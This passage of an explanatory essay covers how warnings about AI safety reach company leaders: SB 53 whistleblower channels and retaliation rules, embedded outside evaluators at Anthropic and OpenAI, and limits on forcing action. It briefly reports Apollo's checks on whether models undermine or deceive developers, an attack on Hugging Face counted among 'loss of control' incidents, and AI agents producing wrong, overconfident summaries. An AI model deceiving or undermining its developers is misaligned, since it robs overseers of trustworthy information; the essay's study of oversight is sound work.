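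The channel is for employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The tester in the invented company would probably be covered. It is less clear who else would be. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

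The quarterly updates to officers and directors must include both the reports and the company's responses. If this requirement is read literally, the board sees the tester's own words. The law withholds a report from any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. But if a tester writes only that the safeguard fails, without accusing anyone, this protection doesn't apply, and the report could go to the vice president who wants to launch.

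The protection against retaliation is narrower than the right to report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to believe in the danger to have a claim under the same chapter if the company then punishes them. Suppose the tester honestly fears a catastrophe because of three failures in ten trials. The tester can use the channel, but if the company identifies and punishes them, a court might decide that three failures did not give them reasonable cause. LawAI also worries that the law's high threshold for catastrophe will discourage people who cannot calculate the harm from a new kind of fault.

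An employee who qualifies for protection has a strong position in court. Once the employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. If such a case followed the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026, the company could not just assert that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company of this size, but an employee who sues can also win damages.

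Legislators removed contractors from the protections, as the California Assembly analysis notes. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The removal also leaves outside evaluators unprotected.

Employees can also go to the state's attorney general. SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees from retaliation if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is such a statement. LawAI calls this the first law to let employees correct a company's statements about its safety framework, though only by telling the government. An employee who knows that test results contradict a chief executive's claim can report them even if the executive was sincere.

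It is too early to say how many people have used these routes. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual report on what employees have disclosed.

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, an anonymous telephone line, in April 2024, before the law required one. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells managers to listen, take concerns seriously and "promptly escalate issues". An undated review by AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. Anthropic had published one about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

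A written policy cannot show whether managers follow it. In a small team, an anonymous report may also be easy to trace. If only four people ran a test, a report that describes it narrows the possible authors to those four. The tester can leave out identifying details, but those may be the details that would convince a director.

### Sending leaders the evidence and asking them to test it

Automated monitors stopped Chinese officials from understating air pollution because the readings need no interpretation. Most safety findings do, so the nearest equivalent is to send the conclusion along with the evidence for it and any objections to it. Anthropic does some of this when it passes employees' criticisms of a draft Risk Report to the chief executive and the board. The case for including evidence and objections rests mainly on disasters it might have prevented. For example, if McCormack's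 summary had included the Columbia engineers' doubts, Ham would have had to address them or openly disregard them.

An organization can also make a committee of directors responsible for asking about safety. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for a board committee, internal controls and outside audits, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee, so its promise to have one may change little. The Countess of Chester Hospital also had a quality and safety committee, and a senior executive told it that the Royal College had raised no immediate concerns.

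Leaders can ask for evidence against a claim instead of asking for reassurance. Paula Vennells asked whether Horizon allowed remote access, but added that she hoped it did not. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a procedure less likely to be swayed by leaders' hopes, in which the developer states its safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or disprove each one.

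Apollo, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, agreed in November to examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, so a chief executive who asks which of the four held up has to get an answer on each, rather than the summary that "Is the model safe?" may produce.

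This gives somebody the job of disagreeing, much like the devil's advocate Bénabou recommended. People may discount an objector who is paid to object, though in the experiment with the imaginary bank project, an auditor's official role seems to have added weight to the warning, at least among undergraduates who had nothing at stake.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would embed outside evaluators, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already committed his company to doing. The evaluators would have "employee-like access". They could help with several kinds of distortion because they can read test results before managers summarize them, do not depend on the company for promotion, and can publish what they find.

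Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, with company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

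Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only organization at the top level. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less than METR does. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will send six people for four months (Apollo Research,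 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from a few subjects such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI approves staff in advance; if anyone else approaches, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
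| Commenting on limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and missing access affect its conclusions |

The rule on conversations matters most for a tester whose warning has been softened. An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list cannot have a substantive talk with Apollo without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

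Apollo also cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that the company had declined to confirm something, though not what, and could take the refusal as bad news, as the boss in the economic models learns to do with silence. A company that expects this has some reason to confirm unwelcome facts.

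The dismissed researcher Tomek Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for having a say over which evaluators and employees take part. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed with the critics about the broken promise but welcomed the program because the evaluators were credible and OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. OpenAI connects the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI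 safety agreement with four firms*.

In December 2026 these arrangements were too new to judge whether they change decisions. Apollo's four months, counted from the announcement, end in March 2027. When the evaluators publish, a chief executive will get their reports in the same words as everyone else, so it will be hard for her to claim that nobody told her.

### Why somebody still has to filter

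ASRS received about 408 reports per working day in 2023, which would take one person almost 14 hours to read at two minutes each. Between 2014 and 2023 NASA took in about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, roughly one for every 600. Its analysts therefore filter far more heavily than any manager in the invented company. This is tolerable because they know aviation, gain nothing from good news, and leave many of the reports in a public database where others can look for what they missed.

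Evaluators can also have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because employee-level access comes with an employee's volume of documents. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice working with them.

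In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators had bypassed the company's managers, but they depended instead on AI summaries that also lost details and doubts. They disclosed this in their report, so readers could allow for it.

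A chief executive could check whether managers' summaries soften bad news by comparing a random sample with the original reports. If managers soften one summary in ten, checking 20 gives her an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). That would tell her whether to trust the summaries in general, but it would be a poor way to find one vital warning, because a sample of 20 from 400 reports has only a 5% chance of including it.

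An open channel can also fill up with complaints about managers, pay and parking. Filtering these out takes judgment, and whoever does it could soften warnings too. A company could show the person who made a report how the summary describes it before the summary goes to the board. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring monthly updates to the employee on what the company has done about the report, but it does not require the company to show them what the directors will read.

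### When leaders hear the warning and go ahead

None of these channels can force a leader to act. ASRS has no authority to correct a hazard and needs the cooperation of those who do. OpenAI's Integrity Line already existed when executives put the schedule ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring. Apollo acknowledges in its principles that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

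Outside readers can still make a finding harder to ignore. A chief executive can overrule a private memo without explaining herself, but if she overrules a published evaluation, reporters, customers and her own staff will ask why. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks this pressure has worked well, because many people in AI companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing them. He wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to resign and speak in public. This is hard to do, and if the objectors leave, the company's leaders may hear less bad news.

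State officials have limited means to stop a company that has heard a warning and gone ahead. Under SB 53, companies must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but LawAI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change course. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law. He did sue OpenAI in November 2026, and said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is not clear whether employees' reports played any part in the suit.

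Even these powers may not last. Wiblin reports that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. Only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin does not list internal reporting channels among the affected state requirements, so employees might still be able to report anonymously to the directors, but the state might lose much of its ability to check what the directors did next. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the parts of the bill that override state law.
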